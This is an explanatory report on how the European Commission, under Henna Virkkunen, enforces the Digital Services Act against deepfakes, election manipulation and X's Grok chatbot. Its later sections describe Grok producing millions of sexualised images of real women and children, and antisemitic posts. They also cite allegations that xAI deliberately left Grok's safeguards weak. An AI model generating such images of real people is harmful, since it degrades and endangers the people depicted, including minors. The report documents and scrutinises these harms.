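# Henna Virkkunen on generative AI, deepfakes and democracy under the Digital Services Act

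## What is Virkkunen responsible for, and what can the Commission do under the Digital Services Act?

Henna Virkkunen is a Finnish politician and, since 1 December 2024, the European Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. The Commission, the European Union's executive arm, enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law that sets duties for online platforms on illegal content, transparency and, for the largest ones, risks to society. Virkkunen is the commissioner publicly accountable for that enforcement.

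Although EU lawmakers settled the text of the DSA shortly before chatbots and image generators reached a mass audience, it has become one of the two main EU laws on deepfakes. Deepfakes are images, video or sound recordings made or altered by AI that falsely appear to show a real person, place or event. The DSA covers the platforms where they spread, and the other law, the AI Act, sets duties for those who make or use AI systems. Some critics think the Commission uses the DSA too slowly, while others, including the US government, object to its reach.

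### Her office

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen nominated Virkkunen on 17 September 2024. Euronews' *Henna Virkkunen becomes EU Commission VP for tech sovereignty* (2024) likened her role to those of Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the outgoing commissioners who had handled digital policy. According to the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* page, she entered the Finnish Parliament in 2007, held three ministerial posts (education, public administration and transport), and then spent ten years in the European Parliament. Her current term ends in 2029.

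Virkkunen has a very broad portfolio, which gives her reasons both to act against platforms and to be lenient with them. In the mission letter that the European Commission (2024) issued on the day of her nomination, von der Leyen gave her semiconductors, supercomputing, cloud services, telecoms networks and AI, along with a guiding role on internal security, border management and disinformation. Much of the AI work is promotion, such as getting start-ups access to supercomputers. On platforms, von der Leyen asked her to ensure that the Commission takes "rapid and effective enforcement actions" under the DSA, and to set up long-term "compliance dialogues" with the companies it regulates. Von der Leyen also told every commissioner to cut companies' reporting obligations by at least 25%.

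Virkkunen is responsible for seeing that the DSA is enforced, with the support of the department for communications networks, content and technology. She cannot open a case or fine a platform on her own, because the DSA gives those powers to the Commission as a body. The Commission's members form a College in which, as von der Leyen wrote, every member is equal, and Virkkunen does her digital work under the President's guidance. If she says in an interview that a platform has obligations, her statement has no legal effect until the Commission adopts a decision.

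### What a very large platform has to do

The strictest duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission designates these platforms, and the duties begin four months after it notifies the company.

At the centre is a risk assessment that the company carries out on itself. Article 34 obliges it to look for "systemic risks" arising from the design of its service or from the way people use it, and names four groups of them:

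- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

An AI-made sexual image of a real woman can pose risks of illegal content, privacy violations and gender-based violence at once. A faked recording of a candidate is an election risk. The company must consider how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising systems affect each risk, and keep the supporting documents for three years in case the Commission requests them. It also pays for an independent audit every year.

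The company must carry out the assessment at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. The Act does not define "critical impact", so a company and the Commission can disagree over whether a launch needed an assessment. Such a disagreement could arise when a social network adds an AI image generator, as X did with its chatbot Grok.

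Article 35 then requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. The last of the article's eleven examples concerns deepfakes. A platform can prominently mark generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble real people, places or events and falsely appear authentic, and give users an easy tool to flag such material. But the list begins with "may include, where applicable", so a platform that leaves deepfakes unmarked has not automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the platform's measures, taken together, fell short of the risk.

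The Commission can fine a platform for a poor risk assessment alone. Its second DSA fine went to Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, over an assessment that Virkkunen said was unspecific and lacked solid evidence. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead* (2026) quotes her describing such assessments as "the backbone of the DSA".

The DSA does not list what content is illegal. In a January answer to the European Parliament, Virkkunen (2026) explained that national law decides this and, "exceptionally", other EU laws. The Act's preamble gives examples, including child sexual abuse images and the unlawful sharing of private images without consent, but the prohibition always has to come from another law. Whether a particular deepfake is illegal can therefore depend on the country. The risk duties also extend to legal content, so a misleading deepfake of a politician may break no law and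 still count as a risk to elections that the platform must assess and reduce.

### How a case proceeds

The Commission does not have to use every power the Act gives it, and some of the steps can overlap. In the usual order they are:

1. Request for information. The Commission can demand documents and explanations before it opens any case. The researcher Matteo Fabbri, in Tech Policy Press' *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement*, describes this as the normal start. A platform that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover.

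2. Order to retain documents. The Commission can oblige a platform to keep whatever it may need to check compliance. This preserves evidence and accuses nobody.

3. Formal proceedings. Suspicion of a breach is enough to open them. From then on the national regulators lose their own powers over the same conduct, so the matter rests with Brussels.

4. Interim measures. If users face an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order a platform to act before the investigation ends. It needs a prima facie finding of a breach, and the order lasts for a fixed, renewable period.

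5. Preliminary findings. The Commission sends the platform its provisional view and the remedies it has in mind. The platform gets access to the file and at least 14 days to reply, and the final decision may rest only on objections it had the chance to answer.

6. Commitments. At any point in the proceedings the platform can offer changes. If the Commission accepts them they become binding and the case ends, though the Commission can reopen it if the platform breaks its word.

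7. Decision. The Commission either closes the case or finds a breach and orders the platform to end it. For an intentional or negligent breach it can add a fine of up to 6% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the previous year.

A platform that ignores the decision faces further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Blocking a service is the last resort, and the Commission has to ask the regulator in the platform's home country to act, with a court there also involved.

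The Digital Services Act sets no deadline for the Commission to reach a decision after it opens proceedings. The only limit is the limitation period for penalties, which is five years. Each investigative step restarts that period, but it expires after ten years at most, not counting time in court.

### The first X case

The case that led to the first DSA fine shows how long this takes in practice. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives the dates when the case was opened and decided.

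| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December 2023 | Commission opens formal proceedings against X | |
| 12 July 2024 | Commission sends preliminary findings | almost 7 months |
| 5 December 2025 | Commission finds a breach and fines X €120 million | almost 17 months |
| February 2026 | X and its owner, Elon Musk, go to court | about 2 months |
| 12 March 2026 | X submits its plan for the blue checkmark | about 1 month |
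| 15 June 2026 | National regulators give their opinion on X's plan for advertising and data | about 3 months |
| 15 July 2026 | Commission accepts that plan | 1 month |
| 24 September 2026 | US government applies to join the court case | about 10 weeks |

None of the three breaches involved AI. The best known concerned the blue checkmark, which X sold as a sign of a "verified" account. Anyone could buy one without X meaningfully checking who was behind the account, which the Commission considered deceptive design, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X also fell short of its duties to maintain the public archive of advertisements required by Article 39 and to give researchers access to public data. Its terms of service barred researchers from collecting posts automatically, and its application process created further obstacles, according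 to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Announcing the fine, Virkkunen said such practices "have no place online in the EU", as reported in IAPP's *European Commission fines X 120M euros for DSA violations*.

The parts of the investigation closest to deepfakes took longer. Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* noted in 2024 that the Commission was still examining X's handling of illegal content and information manipulation. Pingen found that work still under way in January 2026, 25 months after the investigation opened. This is probably because judging whether a platform has done enough about a risk takes far more evidence and argument than checking whether an advertising archive has the features the law requires.

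After the decision, X had 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on advertising and data. The requirements differ because the Act requires an audited action plan only for breaches of the special duties of very large platforms, while the ban on deceptive design, which covers the checkmark, applies to online platforms generally. Agence Europe's *X undertakes to make “changes” to its auditing system* reported that X filed its checkmark proposal on 12 March. Four months later, Punto Informatico's *DSA* found no indication of whether the Commission would accept it.

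Punto Informatico lists the action plan's nine measures. X is to speed up an advertising archive that took 200 seconds to respond, show results on the page instead of in separate Excel files, and publish the full content of each advertisement. It is also to give eligible researchers free data and permission to scrape public posts.

According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, found the changes in X's plan partly adequate but judged the whole plan insufficient because it considered the audit arrangements too weak. The law obliges the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's view, but not to follow it. The Commission accepted the plan a month later, after clarifying several points that X must consider. X has six months to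 carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit, which will arrive more than three years after the case began.

### What Washington objects to

X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Theirs is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The US government has applied to intervene on their side, but must first show an interest in the result. The application could fail. The first Trump administration tried and failed to join Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill, as 杨 reported for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *美国政府支持马斯克，寻求加入X与欧盟1.2亿欧元罚款诉讼，指责欧盟监管越权*.

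The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) sets out the legal objections. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accuses the Commission of pursuing American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The department also disputes how the Commission identifies a service's "provider". It argues that the Commission looked past the corporate structure to a shareholder, drawing in Musk as a private individual and companies of his that are unrelated to X.

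The point about jurisdiction looks weak as applied to X itself. The DSA covers services offered in the EU wherever the company is based, and X falls under the strictest rules because it has so many users there. Who counts as the provider is a harder question, and more money depends on the answer. The department quotes the decision as referring to the turnover of a "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Elon Musk", or alternatively that of X Holdings. Fines are capped at 6% of the provider's turnover, so the cap is much higher if the provider includes Musk's other businesses, both in this case and in any later one against X.

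US officials also make the broader political charge that the DSA amounts to online censorship. This case is poor evidence for that charge, because the Commission's order concerned checkmarks, advertising records and data access, and did not require X to remove any posts. The Act's terms also do not single out American firms. The law professor Steve Peers (2026) counts nearly half of the companies with designated services as non-American, including TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com, although some American companies run several platforms each.

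Washington was calling for the EU to roll back its digital rules well before the court filing. When Armangau and Mc Mahon asked Virkkunen about these calls in January 2026, in *Virkkunen warns X of ‘clear obligations’ amid EU investigation into Grok*, she answered that the rules were "very important for Europeans". After the US application, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate to protect its citizens and that the Commission had plenty of evidence for the court. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, report that he also expected no harm to wider relations with Washington, including the tariff talks, saying that from the Commission's perspective "nothing will change because of a DSA case".

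## What does Virkkunen say about AI, elections and democracy?

Virkkunen's statements about elections focus mostly on platforms. She argues that foreign states and hidden networks use them to manipulate voters, and that recommendation algorithms can make the problem worse. She began speaking publicly about AI-made content later, mainly in connection with sexual images and labelling. Generative AI is much more prominent in the Commission's advice to platforms on elections, the first version of which dates from before she took office.

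### The speech of January 2025

Virkkunen set out her position to Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 21 January 2025, seven weeks into the job. MEPs wanted faster and stronger action after recent developments at X and Meta, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief defends Commission's digital enforcement in face of criticism*.

The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 21 January 2025* (2025) records Virkkunen giving two examples of interference. One was "Doppelganger", a Russian influence operation on Facebook and Instagram. The other was Romania's presidential election, which the Constitutional Court had annulled after declassified documents alleged a coordinated manipulation campaign on TikTok. The Commission had opened formal proceedings over both.

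As a remedy, she pointed to the DSA's risk duty, which she said could oblige platforms to change their algorithms, design or content moderation. She said ten proceedings had been opened so far and described new demands on X, including requests for internal documents on its recommendation system and access to the technical interfaces that show how posts go viral. She also repeated a promise to double the DSA enforcement team to 200 people by the end of 2025.

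Virkkunen was more cautious about the speed of enforcement, which she said takes "careful detective work", solid evidence and decisions that survive in court. Andreas Schwab, speaking for the centre-right EPP group, thanked her for putting legal certainty first. Seven Spanish Social Democrats, however, submitted the same written statement, in which they called the Commission's recent silence unacceptable and demanded quick conclusions on X, Facebook and TikTok. In her closing remarks, Virkkunen promised to finish the open cases "as early as legally possible".

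She did not mention AI-made content in either speech. The law still covers it, because the risk duty applies to faked and genuine videos alike. The omission shows that she thought the danger at the time lay in who was coordinating the posts and how the algorithms spread them.

### When AI-made content enters her account

AI was a minor topic in Virkkunen's remarks in June 2025, when the radio network Euranet Plus interviewed her at its summit. *Henna Virkkunen, Executive Vice-President of the European Commission (in English) 5* (2025) summarises her message as a call for platforms to do better, with education and regulation also needed to keep democracy alive "in the age of AI", which is the broadcaster's phrase. Agora's *Charting a path through the digital world* quotes her naming electoral integrity, disinformation and foreign interference when discussing the planned European Democracy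 Shield.

In January 2026, Virkkunen criticised X's chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualised images of women and children. Eunews (2026) quotes her calling the feature "unacceptable". Her objection concerned the people in the images and X's duties under the DSA, and she did not link it to elections.

Just before 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules under the AI Act began to apply, Virkkunen posted that "deepfakes will have to be labelled" and that AI-generated content would also need machine-readable marks. She presented this as a step towards AI that people and businesses can trust. In another post, she asked platforms to act decisively during crises, monitor more and work more closely with fact-checkers.

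In Parliament on 3 December 2026, Virkkunen committed the Commission to effective enforcement of the new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to Πιτσιλλούδης (2026, *Μέτρα κατά διαδικτυακής βίας μέσω ΤΝ παρουσίασε η Βίρκουνεν στο ΕΚ*).

Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for democracy and justice, links generative AI to elections more directly than any other commissioner. CBN reports that he warned of "hyper-realistic deepfakes" and automated, personalised disinformation that can spread quickly and at scale. McGrath led the work on the Democracy Shield with Virkkunen's support, which may partly explain why she says less about AI in her own statements on elections.

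### What the Commission asks of platforms

The European Commission adopted its first election guidelines, *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms*, in April 2024. The section on generative AI distinguishes between services that people can use to make misleading content and services that spread it, and a social network with its own image generator falls into both categories.

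For services that create content, the Commission recommends:

- making AI output detectable, for instance with watermarks (hidden signals in the file) or metadata, above all when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties
- basing answers about elections on reliable sources such as electoral authorities, and warning users that the system can make mistakes
- testing the system for election risks before release, then releasing it in stages
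- filtering out prompts that break the platform's own rules on elections

Services that spread content should label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels on when users share them. They should detect watermarks left by other companies' tools and let advertisers label AI-made material. They should "significantly decrease the reach and impact" of AI content that contains false claims about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities. The Commission wants election measures in place between one and six months before an electoral period and for at least a month afterwards.

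All of this is advice, and the AI recommendations apply only as far as they are technically feasible. Only the DSA's general duty to reduce risks is binding. But platforms know from the advice what their regulator considers good practice, and if the Commission opens a case against a platform that ignored the advice on watermarks, the platform will need to explain convincingly what it did instead.

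The European Commission is revising its 2024 election guidelines under the Digital Services Act. On 10 November 2026 it published a draft and gave interested parties until 23 November to comment. In *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, it cited rapid changes in generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation. The table compares the 2024 text with the main changes that the Commission lists in *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines*.

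| Subject | 2024 guidelines | November 2026 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfakes | Clear labels that stay on when users share the content | The same, and fast removal of illegal deepfakes of candidates |
| Recommendation algorithms | Limit the spread of deceptive AI content; assess the systems regularly | Test for manipulation before every national election; record all changes in the six months before a vote |
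| Candidates | Rules against impersonation | Dedicated channels to platforms and swift handling of threats, harassment and impersonation |
| Reporting | A review after the election, with a public version | A report to the Commission and national authorities within 30 days, with a public version |

The deadline for reports and the record of algorithm changes are bigger changes than the labelling advice, which is hardly new. They would give investigators evidence that investigators otherwise have to request after the event.

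The European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published the *European Democracy Shield* on 12 November 2025. It is a strategy paper and creates no new duties for platforms by itself. Its most concrete addition is a centre that links existing networks, including the EU diplomatic service's Rapid Alert System. According to RTÉ, the centre is also open to countries applying to join the EU and has a forum for researchers, fact-checkers, civil society groups and media companies. The centre can help governments notice a disinformation campaign sooner, but getting a platform to act on one still depends on the DSA.

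### The TikTok case

The Romanian case is the main test of whether the Commission can enforce the election duties, and it has moved slowly. Călin Georgescu, an independent candidate, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. Romanian authorities then sent the Commission classified documents describing massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, allegedly amplified by bot networks. In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result and the Commission opened formal proceedings.

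On 8 October 2026, 22 months later, the Commission was still asking TikTok for large amounts of information and evidence. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that other European elections could supply further evidence about how TikTok and other platforms behave during campaigns (DailyBusiness.ro, *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România*, 2026). He added that the Commission was trying only to make sure that the result reflects the voters' choice, not to influence who wins. TikTok has reported removing six covert influence networks aimed at Romanian audiences in 2024.

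A wider inquiry may produce a stronger case, but it also delays an answer for Romanian voters, who have since chosen a president in a rerun. In September, Nathalie Loiseau, the MEP who chairs the Parliament's special committee on the Democracy Shield, called on the Commission to publish the results of its platform investigations. The matter could not remain a discussion between platforms and bureaucrats, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). Veridica's *Breaking Fake News* also describes the outcome as still awaited.

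In November 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of breaking EU rules through the "rabbit hole" effect, as Sîrbu (2026) reported in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*. The accusation concerned a separate issue and does not settle whether TikTok did enough to protect the Romanian election.

### How far deepfakes have affected elections

The Romanian case is weak evidence about deepfakes because the allegations that led to it concerned disinformation campaigns and bots, and bots can promote genuine videos as easily as fake ones.

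There are clearer examples elsewhere, but they do not show that a deepfake decided an election. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but the result does not show how many votes the clip changed, if any. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing, but she won easily. The tools have improved since both elections, so these cases are a poor guide to what a well-timed fake could do in a close race today.

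There is better evidence for a different kind of harm, to politicians themselves. Sexual deepfakes seldom try to change what voters believe about a policy or a candidate's record. The argument that they damage democracy is that they humiliate women in public life and so discourage them from speaking, standing for office or staying in it, which would leave voters with fewer candidates to choose from.

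*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and cites research by HateAid, a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse. In that research, 22% of the women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work altogether. The figure covers online abuse of every kind and doesn't show how many women left, but it makes the argument plausible.

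Their own contribution is an audit. Between 26 and 30 September 2026 they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs, using Google's search tools so that they never had to visit the sites or download images. They found 50 MEPs affected, 46 of them women, or about one in six women in the Parliament. "Affected" covers very different situations:

| What the search found | MEPs |
| --- | --- |
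| Manipulated sexual imagery of the MEP, still online | 8 |
| A page that puts the MEP's biography or portrait beside a link to an AI "nudifier" app | 22 |
| An active page in the MEP's name, raw material, or a request for images in a forum | 11 |
| A search result that remains although the content can no longer be found | 37 |
| A search result that remains although authorities have taken down the site | 26 |

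The rows add up to more than 50 because one MEP can appear in several. All eight MEPs in the first row are women, or roughly one in 35 female MEPs. The 22 in the second row face a real threat because the page invites visitors to make an image, but this does not prove that anybody made one. The 37 are the weakest evidence, since site owners also use politicians' names just to attract searches and some of those pages may never have held any content. Some of the 200 sites were known for leaked or candid photographs, so a match there may not involve AI.

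The audit could also have missed a lot, because it relied on Google's results and so could not find images in private chats or on sites that Google does not list.

Other counts use different groups and definitions. In early October the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, told MEPs that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). "Targeted" can include people whose names appear without any image. *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, a campaign page by the Parliament's Greens/EFA group, gives a figure of 147 politicians across Europe, 138 of them women. That figure probably comes from national parliaments, which Shultz and colleagues had audited earlier, and it should not be added to the 50.

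The findings also show a limit to what Virkkunen can achieve through the DSA. Shultz and colleagues point out that most of the sites are small, and often registered or hosted outside the EU. They do not have to assess risks, and only have to respond when someone reports illegal content. Google Search is subject to the strictest rules, but it still returned results for ten MEPs from CFAKE, a site that authorities had seized in June.

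### The free-speech objection

Several MEPs told Virkkunen in January 2025 that the DSA threatens free expression. Kinga Gál, of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group, accused the left and "Brussels bureaucrats" of wanting to use it to silence certain opinions. Ivaylo Valchev, of the conservative ECR group, objected that it let fact-checkers decide what is true. Both cited Mark Zuckerberg's admission that platforms had censored content under government pressure. Jadwiga Wiśniewska, also of the ECR, accepted the law's stated purpose but attacked Poland's plan for implementing it, which she said would let authorities block content on unclear criteria and without involving a court.

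The pressure that Valchev described came from the US government, so Zuckerberg's admission is not evidence about the DSA. But it does illustrate a stronger version of the objection, which doesn't assume bad faith by the Commission. The Commission can tell a platform to reduce risks to "civic discourse", a term wide enough to include lawful political argument, and fine it heavily for doing too little. The company loses almost nothing by hiding one user's lawful post, so it has good reason to hide anything doubtful, especially during a campaign. The Commission never has to order a deletion that a court could review.

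Virkkunen replied in the same debate that "the DSA does not censor content". She said the law provides ways to remove material that other EU or national laws already prohibit, and that beyond this everyone remains entitled to express an opinion. She also pointed to safeguards that require platforms to record their reasons for moderating content in a public database and publish annual reports, and that let users opt out of recommendations based on profiling.

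The reply is convincing on content removal. The Commission has since taken the same position on its draft election guidelines, which it says are content-neutral and do not request the deletion of lawful content. The public database also makes it easier for outsiders to notice if platforms start removing too much.

It is weaker on content that is lawful but misleading. If an AI-made video shows a candidate admitting to a plan to falsify the count, in a country where no law prohibits such a video, the platform should label it and sharply reduce its reach under the 2024 guidelines. The platform may also ban such videos under its own rules if it first weighs the effect on political expression, parody and satire. A label leaves viewers free to watch and judge, but reducing reach means far fewer people see the video, and somebody first has to decide that it is deceptive and not a joke.

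Virkkunen has not said how much risk reduction the Commission may expect from a platform before it becomes control of lawful speech. The question also arises under the new draft, in which the Commission asks platforms to assess suspicious trends before they go viral. A platform that slows such a trend will also reduce the audience of any real people who have joined in.

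## What has the Commission done about AI-generated content on X and Meta?

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January 2026 over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. Users had been using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images. On 3 December 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-made likenesses of public figures. The Commission has not made a final decision in either case.

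### How the Grok case began

Since 2024, X has offered Grok, which users can have write text, make images and add context to other people's posts. The Commission was asking about Grok well before the sexual images spread. On 19 September 2025 it sent X a request for information about Grok that covered antisemitic content Grok's account had posted in mid-2025, according to the Commission press release that IT-Online republished. A month before that request, xAI had introduced a "spicy mode" for sexual content, TechSpot reported.

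The number of sexual images rose sharply after the launch of Grok's image feature, which Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* dates to 29 December 2025. With a photograph and a few words, a user could have Grok undress a real person and post the result on X. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* traces the surge to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

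The Commission first reacted on 5 January, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the material illegal and disgusting, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission “takes very seriously” sexual ‘deepfakes’ of minors*. On 8 January the Commission confirmed that it had ordered X to retain its internal documents on Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission requires X to keep all data on its artificial intelligence*. The order runs until the end of 2026 but did nothing to stop the images.

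Virkkunen also warned publicly that "X now has to fix its AI tool in the EU", and quickly, or the Commission would make full use of the DSA. The Irish MEP Aodhán Ó Ríordáin quoted the warning in a letter to her of 16 January, which the Labour Party (2026) published.

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok to paying users. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* remarked that this merely made it a premium feature. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, paying or not. It also promised to remove posts containing non-consensual nudity or child sexual abuse, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The new limits applied only on X, and the separate Grok app reportedly continued to produce such images.

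### Virkkunen's statement and the formal proceedings

Parliament debated the images on 20 January. Its press service expected MEPs to call for stronger and faster enforcement, according to a briefing from the day before, *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (European Parliament, 2026). Virkkunen told MEPs that the Commission had asked X to remove the feature (Pascarella, *Deepfakes on X*, 2026). She added, according to European Newsroom, that the Commission was examining how far X "may in any case be in breach of the DSA" and would not hesitate to go further if the evidence supported it.

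The words "in any case" matter because X had announced its restrictions six days earlier, and withdrawing a feature after it has caused harm does not make up for failing to assess it before launch.

The Commission opened proceedings the following Monday. In the press release, Virkkunen called sexual deepfakes of women and children "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation". She said the investigation would determine whether X had met its obligations or had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service".

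She was more measured in interviews published the next day. She told Armangau and Mc Mahon that X was "in dialogue with our services", and that the Commission was also analysing risks from Grok beyond the image feature, which X had by then modified. In Euronews' *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules* (2026), she said that the Commission had ordered X "before Christmas" to keep its documents, although this was not publicly confirmed until January.

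### What the Commission is investigating

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out two questions about Grok, and a third about X's recommendation algorithm that belongs to the older case from December 2023:

- Did X diligently assess and reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform? The Commission names the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being.
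- Did X write a risk report on Grok's features, and send it to the Commission, before launching them?
- Did X assess and reduce all the systemic risks of its recommendation algorithm, including those of its planned switch to one based on Grok?

Whether X sent the report in time looks like the simplest question to answer, although X could argue that some stages of Grok's rollout, which began in 2024, lacked the "critical impact" that makes an assessment before launch compulsory. That would be hard to argue about a tool that edits photographs of real people on request.

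The recommendation algorithm affects far more users than the image tool, because it selects what they see. It is also the part of the case most closely related to elections. The Commission does not list elections among the Grok risks, but "all systemic risks" includes them. Virkkunen also mentioned electoral processes when she explained the duty to Euronews.

None of this is a finding yet. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* states as fact that X made no risk assessment before integrating Grok, but the Commission says only that it will investigate whether X made one. The Commission was more definite about the harm, writing that the risks "seem to have materialised".

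The Commission also said it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments. According to heise online, it saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. X therefore probably avoided an emergency order because of the restrictions of 14 January, but they do not settle whether X broke the law before then.

### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 8 January. CCDH used an AI tool to help identify the sexualised images, then extrapolated from the sample to the full total.

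The New York Times (2026) also reviewed Grok's posts over nine days, aiming for a conservative figure. AI Forensics published its own count, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), on 5 January, before the worst was over.

| Who counted | What they counted | Share of images or posts | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | Sexualised images of adults or children | 65% (12,995 of 20,000) | about 3 million |
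| CCDH | Sexualised images of people who are likely children | 0.5% (101 of 20,000) | about 23,000 |
| The New York Times | Sexualised imagery of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| AI Forensics | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |
| AI Forensics | People who look 18 or younger | 2% | none given |

The higher figure in the last row measures something different from CCDH's 0.5%. It includes 18-year-olds, and the people in those images need not be undressed.

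The sample is so large that chance hardly affects the figure of three million. Chance matters more for the figure of 23,000, which is based on 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool, which had to judge age from a picture, could widen that range.

CCDH's definition is a bigger limitation. It covers photorealistic images of people in sexual positions and of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so its total does not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who do not exist, or images made without consent from any that people made of themselves. heise online's *Analyses* describes the whole range of 1.8 to 3 million as sexualised deepfakes, but the counts cannot establish that all of the images were.

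The same caution applies to the images of children. Some of CCDH's examples are clearly serious, such as a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had Grok turn into a picture of her in a bikini. But an image classifier cannot determine whether each of the 23,000 images would legally count as child sexual abuse material, and the Commission itself writes of content that "may amount to" such material.

CCDH also found that on 15 January, the day after X announced its restrictions, 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still publicly accessible in posts. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it. These findings may be more useful for the DSA case than the headline total, because the Commission has to judge whether X's measures worked, not prove how many images there were.

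### Did the Commission act too late?

Most of the MEPs who spoke on 20 January, including Jeroen Lenaers of the centre-right and Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists, wanted the Commission to do more. Veronika Cifrová, a liberal, recalled that when she entered politics, people shared a video of her dancing in a bikini. She said that she could defend herself but that underage girls have no way of deleting such content.

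Ó Ríordáin had made the most specific demands four days earlier. He thought the threshold for decisive action had already been met, and he asked for binding orders that would require X to install verifiable safeguards or disable the features. He also wanted the Commission to prepare the legal basis for banning access to X in the EU.

When the proceedings opened, the Green MEP Alexandra Geese welcomed them and called the case clear-cut, but said they came "too late". Her group, Greens/EFA, cited a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission had earlier halted the investigation because of American tariff threats, but offered no evidence of its own. If the report is right, the Commission delayed for political reasons rather than to gather evidence.

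The Commission opened the case four weeks after the image feature launched, which is quick for an investigation of this kind. The criticism is stronger if the response time is counted from September 2025, when the Commission was already asking X about Grok. It had more than three months to press for a risk assessment before the feature launched.

Virginie Joron, of the right-wing Patriots group, said in the debate that minors need protection "without hypocrisy or excess" and that "banning a tool is not the solution". Her objection applies to Ó Ríordáin's request to prepare a ban on access and to a proposal, backed by about 50 MEPs, to prohibit "nudifier" apps. It applies less to the proceedings, because they could end with an order to make Grok safer on X, and X had already chosen to switch off the disputed function.

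Oliver Marsh of the research organisation AlgorithmWatch considers the investigation too narrow. In *Sexualized images on X*, he argues that the problem of AI-made sexual images on X extends well beyond Grok and that X blocked his organisation's research into them. He quotes a post inviting readers to see a neighbour "without clothes". Making Grok perfectly safe would not remove such posts, but X's general duty to reduce risks covers them too.

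### How X has responded

X at first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said the company removes illegal content and permanently suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is a weak answer to the Commission's questions, which concern how X designed and tested the service, though it may be a fair rule for punishing users.

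The company has since changed its tone. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk first reacted publicly to the images by laughing at them. In November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, X published a long statement about protecting children. The two states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. If they prove it, the evidence would also matter to the Commission, which can fine a platform only for an intentional or negligent breach.

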